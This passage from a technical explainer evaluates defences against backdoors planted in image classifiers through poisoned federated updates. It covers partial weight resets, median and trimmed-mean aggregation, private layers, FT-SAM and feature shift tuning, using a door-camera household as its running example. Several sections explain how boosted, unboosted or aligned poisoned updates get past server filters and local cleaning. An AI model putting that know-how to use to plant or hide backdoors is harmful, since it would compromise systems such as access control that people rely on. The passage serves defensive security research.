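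Chen and colleagues suggest that the gates also help by focusing the model on features that matter in the support set and making it ignore patterns used as triggers. A gate can suppress a trigger that works through a feature that also varies in clean photographs, but not one that works through a feature that is zero in every clean photograph. In that case the gate multiplies zero and receives no gradient, like the trigger weight in the earlier two-feature example. None of the experiments removes only the gates, so their contribution is unknown.

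### Why mixing in random weights can help

In the two-feature example, the infected weights were 2 for the ordinary evidence and 6 for the trigger, so an image of something else with the trigger added scored −2 + 6 = 4. We now treat that score as a quantity inside the extractor, where positive values place an image near the target's photographs. We also ignore the random part of the reset for now, because it averages zero.

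A reset with δ = 0.3 shrinks the weights to 0.6 and 1.8. The backdoor still works at this point, because both weights have shrunk by the same factor and the triggered image scores −0.6 + 1.8 = 1.2. The user then trains on clean examples, which restore the weight on the ordinary evidence but give the trigger weight no gradient because they don't contain the trigger. Once the first weight is back to 2, the triggered image scores −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, so the backdoor no longer works.

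With δ = 0.6, the trigger weight is still 3.6 after the reset. Restoring the first weight to 2 gives −2 + 3.6 = 1.6, so the trigger still works. The threshold in this example is δ = 1/3, but that value comes from the invented weights and does not explain why 0.3 worked in the experiments.

The reset also speeds up training, because smaller weights make the classifier less confident and its gradients larger. With the same step size of 0.1, the ordinary evidence needs about 4,000 steps to outweigh the trigger without a reset, about 360 with δ = 0.6 and about 55 with δ = 0.3. Long fine-tuning and the partial reset both help the ordinary evidence outweigh the trigger, but the reset makes the required training feasible.

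In the real network the random part is more important than this example suggests. Because the four-layer network rescales each filter's output, multiplying all of a filter's weights by 0.3 leaves that output almost unchanged, but adding noise does change it. The size of the change depends on how large the trained weights are relative to the random ones. If they are about the same size, δ = 0.3 leaves a filter made mostly of noise. If the trained weights are five times as large, they still outweigh the noise by about two to one. Chen and colleagues likewise describe choosing δ as choosing the ratio between the sizes of the trained and random weights. The same δ may therefore disturb some models much more than others.

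Mixing old and random weights was already known outside security as "shrink and perturb", which Ash and Adams introduced in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They found that when training data arrives in batches, a network that continues from its old weights ends up clearly worse than one retrained from scratch on all the data so far. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes their remedy as λθ + γθ_init, where λ controls the shrinking and γ the noise. In that setting the mixture did better than starting from scratch, so a partial reset need not destroy what a network has learned. However, one of their experiments on small colour photographs supplied 10,000 images at a time, while the household has 25 in total to repair whatever the noise damages.

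Ash and Adams also varied the shrinking and the noise separately. Chen and colleagues set both with a single parameter, δ (λ = δ and γ = 1 − δ), so their results cannot show which of the two weakens the backdoor.

### Results with 30% of the received weights

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on the same infected models as in the long fine-tuning experiment, with four users and 5-way 5-shot tasks. The table compares the defence with 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, labelled "Ordinary". Where a cell has two numbers, the second is for triggered images held back from the attacker's training. The fourth column covers tasks in which the backdoor class is one of the user's own five, with correct labels. Clean accuracy is for classes outside meta-training.

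| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, defended | Attack success, defended, backdoor class in the support set | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | above 80% | about 20% | about 0% | above 99% | above 96% |
| mini-ImageNet | 75% / 50% | about 20% | about 10% | about 50% | about 35% |
| CelebA | 100% / 92% | about 50% | about 45% | 74% | about 70% |

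Cleaning works most clearly on Omniglot. When the backdoor class is outside the task, the model assigns triggered drawings to the target about as often as it would by guessing. When the class is among the five options, the model hardly ever misclassifies them as the attacker intended. Cleaning lowers accuracy by about three points.

On mini-ImageNet the trigger also seems to have stopped working. When the yawl is one of the five options, the model labels about 10% of the triggered boats as arctic foxes, roughly the same rate as before the attack. A model with 35% accuracy that spread its errors evenly over the four wrong answers would make this mistake 16% of the time. But 35% accuracy is poor, since guessing gives 20% and the model's accuracy was about 60% before the attack.

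The defence is inadequate for faces, which matter most to the household with the door camera. In the experiment reported in the 2022 article, an intruder in the right hat would still pass as the targeted resident about 50% of the time, or 45% if the man is registered as one of the five people in the support set. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues instead state that the defence reduces attack success on CelebA to 40%. The experimental section is the better guide because it separates the two cases, though the lock would be unsafe even at 40%.

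The loss in accuracy depends on the model used for comparison. The defended face model is about four points less accurate than the infected one after long fine-tuning, but about 15 points less accurate than the shared model before the attack. Chen and colleagues put the loss at about 10 points on CelebA and 20 on mini-ImageNet, in a comparison with a filter that runs on the server.

### Choosing how much to keep

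The best δ varied by dataset. At δ = 0.6, the backdoor survived on Omniglot. On CelebA, the attack success rate was about 90%, almost as high as with no defence, and accuracy was about 70%. Chen and colleagues call that accuracy an improvement, although they give about the same figure for δ = 0.3. But on mini-ImageNet, δ = 0.6 still removed the backdoor, with accuracy similar to that at δ = 0.3.

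Keeping twice as much of the received model should have preserved more of its ability, but on mini-ImageNet it made little difference. Either even 40% noise is enough to ruin the features for photographs this difficult, or much of the loss comes from something other than the reset, such as the change of classifier. Testing the matching classifier at δ = 1, with no reset, would help decide between these explanations, but neither the 2020 paper nor the 2022 article includes such a test.

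Chen and colleagues tried two further values of δ on Omniglot. Accuracy was three points lower at δ = 0.2 than at δ = 0.4, on both the meta-training classes and new ones. They plot the attack success rates for these settings but don't give the numerical values, and conclude that more randomness helps until noise dominates the model.

They leave the choice of δ to future work, and it is a serious obstacle for a real user. The experimenters had the triggered photographs, so they could see that δ = 0.6 failed on faces. A household sees only clean accuracy, which was about 70% with either setting, so it can't tell that one of them leaves the backdoor almost intact. Lowering δ until accuracy starts to drop is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the trigger has stopped working.

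### Which part does the work?

To separate the effect of the reset from that of the matching classifier, Chen and colleagues applied the same reset, with δ = 0.3, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. On Omniglot this worked about as well as the full defence, except for one of the three honest users when the backdoor class was in the support set. Fine-tuning with the same settings but no reset had left the attack's success rate above 80%, so the reset seems to account for nearly all of the cleaning on this dataset.

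On mini-ImageNet, the reset with ordinary fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to 30%, and the full defence lowered it to 20%. With correctly labelled boats in the support set, the rates were 20% and 10%. The rate on held-back images started at about 50%, so by that measure the reset accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement and the matching classifier for the rest.

The order is reversed on faces. The reset with ordinary fine-tuning brought the attack success rate down to between 20% and 30%, well below the 45% to 50% of the full defence, while accuracy fell from above 70% to about 60%. Resemblance between the man in the hat and the target, which would fool a clean model too, could account for some of the full defence's 50%. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because the same photographs fooled the ordinary classifier only half as often after the same reset.

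One possible reason is that matching is better at preserving the received features, good and bad. It can use whatever similarity the extractor still measures, without training a new layer from 25 photographs. If the extractor still places the man in the hat near the target, matching will use that similarity too. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that faces need a stronger extractor and a better comparison mechanism because the classes are so alike. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't test either.

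No experiment tests the matching classifier without any reset. The closest setting is δ = 0.6, where the defence failed on Omniglot and left the attack success rate at 90% on faces, so replacing the classifier is clearly not enough in those two cases. It may contribute more on mini-ImageNet, since the defence worked there at both settings, but Chen and colleagues don't report ordinary fine-tuning with δ = 0.6 for comparison.

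#### Prototypes in place of matching

In an appendix to the 2022 article, Chen and colleagues replace the matching network with a prototypical network, which uses straight-line distance instead of cosine. They keep δ = 0.3 and test on Omniglot and CelebA. On Omniglot, the attack success rate was between 5 and 45 points higher than with matching, and accuracy was about 7 points lower. On CelebA, the attack success rate was about 10 points lower, but accuracy fell by a further 15 to 20 points. The CelebA model was right only 50% to 55% of the time, which may partly explain the lower attack success rate.

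Straight-line distance normally works better than cosine for this type of network. Snell and colleagues found that it improved accuracy substantially on mini-ImageNet, and in the 2019 comparison by Chen and colleagues, prototypical and matching networks were within a point of each other at 5 shots. The reset may explain the reversal, because random weights can change the length of a feature list as well as its direction, and length affects straight-line distance but not cosine. Chen and colleagues also conclude that matching is more robust to noise, but they report no run without noise that would confirm it.

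#### Practising again before adapting

Since the reset damages the features, a user might try to rebuild them with more meta-training. In experiments on mini-ImageNet and CelebA, Chen and colleagues had each honest user run 100 or 1,000 more Reptile episodes on that user's own data before the final fine-tuning. This either changed the results little or lowered both the attack success rate and the accuracy.

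This is a weak test of the idea. The 2020 version of the experiments trained the shared model on 100,000 episodes, so even the longer treatment used only 1% as many. The household also has too little data for this treatment. It has five people, whereas each honest user in the face experiments could build practice tasks from hundreds of other people's photographs.

In one run on mini-ImageNet, after 100 extra episodes, ordinary fine-tuning began with accuracy no better than guessing, and the attack success rate was high from then on. The matching version did not fail this way. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning after a reset can behave unpredictably and that matching is steadier. They may be right, but their evidence is a single run.

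### Does the reset merely destroy the model?

A model made of 70% noise could lose its backdoor simply because it has lost everything else it learned. Training the same network from scratch on the same 25 photographs, which corresponds to δ = 0, would test this. That network cannot inherit a backdoor, so the defence is worth using only if it produces a more accurate model. Neither version of the study reports this baseline.

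Hsu, Levine and Finn (2018) measured something close to it in *Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning*, where they trained a separate four-layer network from random weights for each of 1,000 small tasks. Vinyals and colleagues provide two more comparisons, one that matches raw pixels with no network and one that matches the features of an ordinary classifier not trained for matching. All the figures below are for 5-way 5-shot tasks with new classes.

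| Model | Omniglot | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Matching raw pixels (Vinyals and colleagues) | 63.2% | 26.6% |
| Network trained from scratch (Hsu and colleagues) | 74.8% | 38.5% |
| Infected model after the defence, δ = 0.3 (Chen and colleagues) | above 96% | about 35% |
| Matching an ordinary classifier's features, no reset (Vinyals and colleagues) | 95.0% | 46.0% |
| Infected model after ordinary fine-tuning (Chen and colleagues) | above 99% | about 50% |
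| Matching network trained for the purpose (Vinyals and colleagues) | 98.9% | 56.2% |

The objection fails on Omniglot. The defended model no longer has the backdoor, and it scores more than 20 points higher than a network trained from scratch, so it has kept most of what it learned in meta-training. Random damage, however extensive, would not remove the backdoor while preserving that much of the learning.

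On mini-ImageNet the objection largely holds. The defended model is no more accurate than a network trained only on the support set, and it may be slightly worse. The three-point gap is too small to interpret, because Hsu and colleagues used half as many filters in each layer and results from scratch vary between studies. For 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, Hsu and colleagues report 27.6%, while Khodadadeh, Bölöni and Shah (2018), in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification*, report 24.2%. Still, the received model clearly gives no gain as large as the one on Omniglot.

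Chen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a limitation of matching networks. That is probably not the full explanation, since matching networks trained for the purpose do far better in the table with extractors of this size. Even matching on the features of an ordinary classifier reached 46%. The change of classifier may cause some of the drop in accuracy, because Reptile trained these features for a different kind of final layer. The reset and the tiny support set probably cause much of the rest.

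There is no suitable baseline for faces. Hsu and colleagues also used CelebA, but their tasks involve deciding which of two groups a face belongs to, based on attributes such as hair and age, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The defended model's 70% accuracy among five strangers suggests that it has kept useful features, but its 50% attack success rate suggests that it has also kept part of the backdoor.

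A user can run the missing comparison without knowing the trigger. They set aside one photograph at a time, train the repaired model and a blank network on the other 24, and count how many of the 25 set-aside photographs each one classifies correctly. A test this small can't distinguish 35% accuracy from 38%, but it would usually reveal a difference as large as the one on Omniglot. If the repaired model has no clear advantage, the user loses little accuracy by using the blank network, which has no inherited backdoor to remove.

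## When is cleaning by the user better than filtering at the server?

A user who cleans an infected model may end up with one that performs little better than an untrained network. It would be better to keep the poisoned contribution out of the shared model, which a server can do by filtering updates, though this reduces privacy somewhat. Chen and colleagues designed their local defence for federations that use secure aggregation, where the server never sees an individual update.

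### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that give the server the sum of the users' updates and nothing else. One common version hides each update behind random numbers that cancel out in the total. Take a single weight and three users, A, B and C, who want to change it by 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5. A and B agree on a secret number, say 5, which A adds to its update and B subtracts. A and C do the same with 7, and B and C with 4. The server receives:

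A: 0.2 + 5 + 7 = 12.2

B: 0.3 − 5 + 4 = −0.7

C: 1.5 − 7 − 4 = −9.5

The three numbers add up to 2.0, the correct sum, so the server can compute the average change, but it can't infer anything from any one number alone.

The server sees only the total, 2.0, so it can't tell that C's update of 1.5 looks suspicious next to 0.2 and 0.3. Honest updates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 would have produced the same total. A protocol that returns only a sum therefore rules out filters that compare users with one another, and an attacker can boost an update without anyone seeing it. More general cryptographic methods could in principle compute other functions of the hidden numbers, but they would need much more computation.

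The server can still add random noise to the total, which requires no inspection. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested noise on users' updates in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* and found that enough noise to weaken a backdoor also reduced clean accuracy considerably.

### A median against one boosted update

If the server can see individual updates, it can replace the average with a coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle of the users' values for each weight. Suppose three users send 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 for one weight, and the 1.5 comes from an attacker who wanted a change of 0.5 and tripled it before sending. The average is 0.67, slightly more than the attacker wanted. The median is 0.3, because it doesn't depend on how far the 1.5 is above the other values.

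C still has some influence, because sending −1.5 would have made the median 0.2. But a single attacker can't move the median outside the range between the two honest values. With two attackers among the three users, this protection disappears.

Chen and colleagues tested the median on mini-ImageNet and CelebA against the same single attack, boosted threefold, that they used in their other experiments. Before the attack, the model trained with the median was as accurate as one trained with averaging, even though the users were training on different classes and their updates could have disagreed too much for a median to be useful. The median stopped the attack with only a minor loss of accuracy. Local cleaning lowered accuracy by about 20 points on mini-ImageNet and about 10 on CelebA, where part of the backdoor survived.

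The median clearly did better in this comparison, but the attack suited it. Chen and colleagues attribute the median's success to the boosting, which made the attacker's numbers much larger than everyone else's. The boosting also made local cleaning harder, because without a filter the attacker's model largely replaced the shared one. They didn't test an unboosted update, which would have entered the average at a third of its strength and might have left the user less to clean.

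A household can't tell whether anyone has attacked the shared model, so it cleans its copy and loses the 10 or 20 points even if nobody has. The server's median filter loses almost no points in either case, but it has to be running when the poisoned update arrives, because it can't repair a model that is already infected.

### Updates that don't stand out

An attacker can shift the median without sending extreme values. If the honest updates to a weight are 0.2 and 0.3, an attacker who sends 0.29 sets the median to 0.29. The gain on one weight is small, but a network has many thousands of weights and the attacker may return in later rounds. The attacker also has more choice when honest users disagree. If their updates are −0.4 and 0.5, it can set the median to any value between them.

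Attackers may not need to disguise their updates. Qin and colleagues studied one infected user among 100. This user followed the training procedure honestly but used doctored data, in which half the images carried a trigger, a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image. The user took part in every tenth round of 1,000 and never boosted its updates. Although about 0.55% of all the training images carried the trigger, the attack success rate reached 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network.

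None of the server filters that Qin and colleagues tested both stopped the attack and preserved accuracy. Multi-Krum, which averages the updates most similar to the others, kept clean accuracy fairly high but didn't stop the attack. Krum, which keeps only the single most typical update, weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy a lot. Limiting the size of each update had no effect when the limit was loose and greatly reduced accuracy when it was strict. They didn't test using the median of the updates.

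*Lurking in the shadows*, by Lyu, Han and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison. They tested with 100 users, 10 of them infected, and the server selected 10 users at random in each round. One of their filters, the trimmed mean, sorts the values for each weight, drops the few largest and few smallest, and averages the rest. With three users and one value dropped at each end, it equals the median.

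The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The first number in each cell is for users who apply ordinary fine-tuning to the shared model. The second is for Per-FedAvg, a federated version of MAML and therefore closer to a few-shot learner. The paper tests two variants of Per-FedAvg, and these figures are for the one that needs less computation because it avoids second derivatives. Without an attack, both rates are about 7%. PFedBA is the paper's own attack, which optimises the trigger as well as the weights. DnC removes the updates that deviate most along their main direction of variation, and FLAME discards outlying clusters, limits the remaining updates and adds noise.

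| Server filter | Boosted 20 times | Not boosted | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% / 19.4% | 43.7% / 89.5% | 98.7% / 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 7.1% / 7.1% | 20.5% / 81.4% | 94.3% / 99.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 7.1% / 7.6% | 34.5% / 71.2% | 98.0% / 100% |
| DnC | 54.0% / 22.6% | 30.4% / 86.9% | 98.0% / 100% |
| FLAME | 7.2% / 6.9% | 64.5% / 36.5% | 94.0% / 99.7% |

Three of the four filters eliminate the boosted attack, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for the median. But boosting didn't help the attacker much here. Under Per-FedAvg, training on doctored images and sending the result without boosting was far more effective, and the trimmed mean reduced that attack's success only from 89.5% to 81.4%. This is a reason not to rely on the median result for few-shot learners. The trimmed mean did better on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, where it lowered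 the same attack's success from 33% to 16%.

Distances between models help explain the pattern. On Fashion-MNIST, *Lurking in the shadows* reports the straight-line distance between the attacker's model and the previous shared model under eight training methods. Boosted models were 5.7 to 31.9 away, unboosted ones 0.3 to 1.1, and PFedBA's 0.26 to 0.53. All the attackers' models stayed relatively close to the shared model under meta-learning, which looks for a starting point that needs little adjustment. Such a starting point lets a few-shot learner adapt quickly, but it may also make a poisoned update harder to spot.

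### Keeping part of the model private

Personalised federated learning can protect users without detecting an attack. If users keep some layers private (partial sharing) instead of exchanging the whole model (full sharing), no attacker's update can reach those layers. The FedRep method keeps the final classifier private, while FedBN keeps the normalisation layers private.

Qin and colleagues ran four attacks against six personalised methods, with one infected user who only altered data. Methods in which users share the whole model gave little or no protection. One of these, pFedMe, looked safer, but its attack success rate rose by 15 percentage points when users trained longer in each round. FedRep kept the success rate below 20% for the blended trigger and below 10% for the other three attacks. FedBN kept it below 20% for all four on ResNet-18.

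FedBN's protection seems to depend on users having different data. When Qin and colleagues gave each user a random sample from the same set of images, FedBN no longer protected ResNet-18. They argue that private layers trained on similar data turn out similar, so a trigger planted through the attacker's layers also works with other users' layers.

FedRep's shared feature extractor had learned the trigger. When Qin and colleagues plotted the features, most triggered images formed a single cluster. But the honest users' classifiers had trained only on clean images, so they had never learned to connect that cluster with the target class.

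This suggested a way to repair models that users had shared in full. In Simple-Tuning, the user resets the final classifier to random weights and trains it on local data for ten passes, keeping the extractor frozen. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for models trained by ordinary averaging. "Continued" means training the old classifier further without resetting it.

| Network | Trigger | Attack success, received model | Attack success, continued | Attack success, reset | Clean accuracy, received → reset |
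|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Patch | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% | 78.1% → 80.9% |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% | 78.1% → 81.1% |
| Small network | Patch | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% | 74.4% → 76.0% |
| Small network | Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% | 74.5% → 76.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the reset. Continuing to train the existing classifier and fine-tuning the whole small network for 50 passes both had almost no effect. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for long fine-tuning and for the partial random reset on Omniglot. The accuracy results are more encouraging than theirs, with local repair making the model slightly more accurate because the new classifier suited the user's own mix of classes and the extractor remained intact.

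The task was easier than the household's because each user had about 500 images on average, 20 times as many as the 25 door-camera photographs, and because the ten classes were the same for everyone. Much of the backdoor could therefore sit in the link between features and a fixed output. In a few-shot learner, the surviving backdoor is probably in the features, which Simple-Tuning doesn't change. Even with fixed classes, the trigger still worked on the larger network 39% to 47% of the time.

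#### Attacks that expect local training

Qin and colleagues asked whether someone could design an attack that gets past private classifiers and Simple-Tuning. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* presented one that gets past private classifiers in the same year, by poisoning only the shared extractor. *Lurking in the shadows* followed in 2024 with PFedBA, which aligns learning the backdoor with learning the ordinary task. Against FedRep, PFedBA succeeded 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93.3% on Fashion-MNIST. The paper doesn't test Simple-Tuning, but its reset classifier would probably do little better, since a FedRep classifier has also learned only from clean local data.

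Two other local repairs did weaken PFedBA. One of them, Neural Cleanse, uses clean images to reconstruct a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. On Fashion-MNIST with ordinary fine-tuning, it lowered the attack success rate from 97.4% to 77.0% and reduced accuracy by about two points. With the four server filters, the success rate stayed between 96% and 98%. The user could therefore do more than the server against the stealthiest attack in the paper, though the attack would still usually succeed.

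Some of PFedBA's success may not come from a backdoor. The attacker first searches for a pattern that already fools the current, uninfected model. This is closer to evasion, and it leaves nothing to clean. It's unclear whether the low success rates reported for unattacked models were measured with the finished trigger or a simpler one. Planting the backdoor must matter to some extent, because removing the step that aligns the backdoor task with the main task cut the attack's success against FedRep on Fashion-MNIST from above 87% to below 27% under two of the filters. The natural-feature attack by Fan and colleagues (2025) raises a similar difficulty for any defence that relies on clean local training.

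### Which side should do the work?

If users won't let the server see their updates, privacy alone rules out filters like the median, and local cleaning is the main option left. The same is true for someone who downloads a finished model, since there is no server between them and the supplier. If users do trust the server, perhaps because a few hospitals run it jointly under contract, the median is the better first defence against a crude attack. It protects everyone at once with almost no loss of accuracy.

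The number of infected users affects both defences. A median fails once attackers supply most of the updates in a round, so two attackers are enough when the server combines three updates. Private layers have no such threshold, but they too seem to weaken as attackers become more common. In Qin and colleagues' tests, where one infected user contributed every tenth round, FedRep kept the attacks' success rates below 20%. *Lurking in the shadows* had about one infected user per round, and an ordinary unboosted attack succeeded 59.8% of the time on the same image collection. The two studies also used different triggers, so the number of attackers may not explain the whole gap. In Birhan and colleagues' 2026 study, which also had about one attacker per round, a plain patch defeated private normalisation layers.

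Local repair works better the more clean images the user has, while a server's filter needs no data from the user. A hospital with several hundred labelled scans could reset its classifier, perhaps without losing accuracy. A household with 25 photographs faces the accuracy losses that Chen and colleagues measured, so it has more to gain from a server that filters well.

A federation can combine server filtering with local cleaning when the server can see the updates. Adding the trimmed mean to FedRep lowered that 59.8% to 15.4%, and adding Multi-Krum lowered it to 11.2%, while clean accuracy stayed near 92%. PFedBA still succeeded at least 97% of the time against either combination. Chen and colleagues didn't test their local cleaning on a model trained with the median, so it isn't known whether a gentler reset would be enough once the server has removed the most obvious attacks.

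## What do stronger fine-tuning methods do differently?

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changes a backdoored model, because the model already makes few errors on clean examples. Stronger methods create errors for training to correct. FT-SAM disturbs the weights, feature shift tuning replaces the classifier, and representation-shift removal disturbs the features.

All three methods lowered the average attack success rate to a few per cent in their designers' own tests, but results from other groups are less consistent. The tests used conventional image classifiers, which have a fixed set of classes, so it's uncertain how well the methods would work on a few-shot learner.

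### How little ordinary fine-tuning changes

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured how far the weights move during fine-tuning. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 10% of the training images with a faint Blended trigger. The model classified 93.4% of clean test images correctly and assigned 97.7% of triggered ones to the target class. They then fine-tuned it for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images, which is a hundred times as many as the household with the door camera has. Clean accuracy fell slightly, to 92.5%, and the attack still succeeded 82.2% of the time.

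To see why, Zhu and colleagues examined the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer. They measured how much each filter's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. The filters that responded most strongly to the trigger also tended to have the largest weights. During ordinary fine-tuning, the gradients were very small and about the same size for every filter, so the filters behind the backdoor changed no more than the rest.

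How well ordinary fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on the attack. Across ten attacks, the average success rate after fine-tuning was 38.8%. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the BadNets patch attack (1.7%) but did little against attacks that use a smooth, low-frequency pattern (93.9%) or a trigger that differs from image to image (90.0%).

### FT-SAM: disturbing the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also work well. Ordinary training is satisfied with any weights that give a low error, even if a small change to them would ruin the model. SAM instead minimises the worst error within a certain distance of the current weights. FT-SAM applies this to the fine-tuning of a backdoored model. Write w for the weights, L for the error on the clean examples and ε for a disturbance to the weights. The goal is

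min_w max_ε L(w + ε), with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ρ is the maximum size of the disturbance, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Dividing by T makes the limit relative to each weight's size, so a weight of 6 can move three times as far as a weight of 2 while using the same share of the limit.

Finding the worst disturbance exactly would be slow, so FT-SAM approximates it from the gradient g = ∇L(w). Each training step has two parts:

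ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

The first line gives the disturbance that raises the error fastest. The second calculates the gradient at the disturbed weights but applies it to the original weights, with step size η. The method then discards the disturbance, whereas the partial random reset leaves its noise in the weights for later training to repair.

Suppose two weights, 2 and 6, both have a gradient of 0.1, and ρ is also 0.1. Then Tg is (0.2, 0.6), which has length 0.63, and T²g is (0.4, 3.6). The disturbance is about (0.06, 0.57). The larger weight moves nine times as far as the smaller one, or three times as far relative to its size. The filters behind the backdoor tend to have large weights, so FT-SAM disturbs them more than the others, even though the user doesn't know which filters they are.

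The disturbance also solves the problem of vanishing gradients, because it creates errors for training to correct. Zhu and colleagues found that FT-SAM's gradients were much larger than those of ordinary fine-tuning, and largest for the filters most involved in the backdoor. The filters' weights shrank during training, and they shrank most in the filters that responded most to the trigger.

FT-SAM can still shrink only the weights that receive some gradient from clean images. In the earlier two-feature classifier, setting ρ to 0.5 would let the ordinary evidence outweigh the trigger after about 390 training steps instead of about 4,000. But the trigger's own weight would stay at 6, because its gradient on clean data is zero, which makes its disturbance zero too.

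FT-SAM reduced the average success rate of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10 to 2.5%, with a clean accuracy of 92.1%. The success rate of the Blended backdoor, which had survived ordinary fine-tuning, fell to 4.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the average attack success rate fell from 89.6% to 1.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 56.4% to 52.2%.

The user has to choose ρ. Zhu and colleagues used 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet, and they report stable results over a wide range of values. They also note that a smaller ρ can leave part of a complex backdoor in place but preserves accuracy better when data is scarce.

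### Why a lightly poisoned model can be harder to clean

A backdoor can be harder to remove when the attacker has poisoned fewer images. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* by poisoning 0.5% to 20% of CIFAR-10's training images and then trying two common kinds of fine-tuning. They tried ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network and linear probing, which trains the existing final classifier and keeps the feature extractor frozen.

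Linear probing and full fine-tuning both worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the images. At those rates, linear probing lowered attack success below 5% for all four attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a BadNets patch still succeeded 100% of the time after linear probing and 99.8% of the time after full fine-tuning. A Blended trigger succeeded 99.0% of the time after linear probing and 82.4% after full fine-tuning.

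Min and colleagues attribute this to how the network arranges its features. In their two-dimensional plots, triggered images form a separate cluster when the poisoning rate is 10%, but are mixed in with genuine images of the target class when it is 1%. The classifier can easily stop linking a separate cluster to the target class without affecting clean images. If triggered and genuine images have nearly the same features, no change to the final classifier can separate them.

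The number of poisoned images makes this plausible. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so at a 10% poisoning rate the training set contains about as many triggered images as genuine images of the target class. At 1% it contains only 500 triggered images. That may be too few for the network to form a separate category, so it may learn to treat the trigger as another sign of the target class.

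The poisoning rate is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues also used 10% poisoning, and their triggered images stayed clustered, yet the backdoor survived fine-tuning of the whole network. The two groups used slightly different networks, and Min and colleagues tried several learning rates. Two-dimensional plots of hundreds of features can also mislead, because they don't preserve distances.

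### Feature shift tuning: replacing the classifier

If the clean and triggered features are mixed, a repair has to move them apart. Min and colleagues first tried two simple ways to do this. In the first, they reinitialized the classifier with random weights, froze it and trained only the feature extractor. This is the reverse of Simple-Tuning, which Qin and colleagues had designed for federated learning. In the second, they also reinitialized the classifier but trained the whole network.

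In tests on four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, the average attack success rate was 89.9% before any repair. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 74.4%. Resetting the classifier and then training the whole model reduced it to 52.6%, and training the features against a frozen random classifier reduced it to 15.1%. The frozen classifier worked best because the features had to change to fit it. But it also reduced clean accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%, because a random classifier is a poor target for the features.

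Feature shift tuning combines the two. It starts from a random classifier and trains the whole network, but it penalises the new classifier for resembling the old one. Write θ for the extractor's weights, w for the new classifier's weights and w₀ for those of the compromised classifier. The method solves

min_{θ,w} L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies the two lists of weights entry by entry and adds up the results. The setting α controls how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary error L.

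Suppose the old classifier has two weights, (3, 4), so its length is 5. A new classifier with the same weights has an inner product of 25 with the old one. A classifier at right angles to the old one, (4, −3), gives 0, and one in the opposite direction, (−3, −4), gives −25. Without the length constraint, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by making the weights larger, for example to −250 with (−30, −40). The program prevents this by rescaling the new weights w to the length of the old weights w₀ after every step. This also speeds up training, so Min and colleagues needed only 10 passes over the data on CIFAR-10.

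The new classifier must still classify clean images correctly, so the extractor has to move their features to match it. Training includes no triggered images, so it doesn't directly move their features. Suppose the old classifier recognised the target class by the first of two features, and the trigger worked by raising that feature. The new classifier uses the second feature instead, and training moves the features of the target's clean images to match. Triggered images may still have a high first feature, but it no longer counts towards the target. This is only an intuition, because the features of triggered images might move along with those of the target's clean images if the trigger uses the same filters.

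The method's designers tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images, or 2% of the training set, against seven attacks with poisoning rates from 0.3% to 5%. The average attack success rate fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only one point, to 93.1%. The penalty was essential, since raising α from 0 to 0.1 quickly lowered the attack success rate below 5% against BadNets and Blended.

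The penalty also seems to stop the backdoor from coming back. On GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes, the attack success rate rose as training continued with both simpler methods but stayed low with feature shift tuning. A user who relies on a simple reset of the classifier could therefore make the attack more successful by training longer to be safe.

Feature shift tuning depends on the penalty covering the right layers. Min and colleagues tested it on VGG19, whose classifier has several layers, and found that penalising only the last one failed to remove backdoors. Penalising all the classifier's layers lowered the average attack success rate to 6.2%, though the rate varied much more between attacks than on ResNet-18.

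### Representation-shift removal: disturbing the features

The third approach estimates what the trigger does inside the model and trains the model to resist it. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) work with the features just before the final classifier. A trigger changes these features, and they assume the change is roughly the same for every image. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't observe this change, so the method estimates it as the smallest change that would have the same effect.

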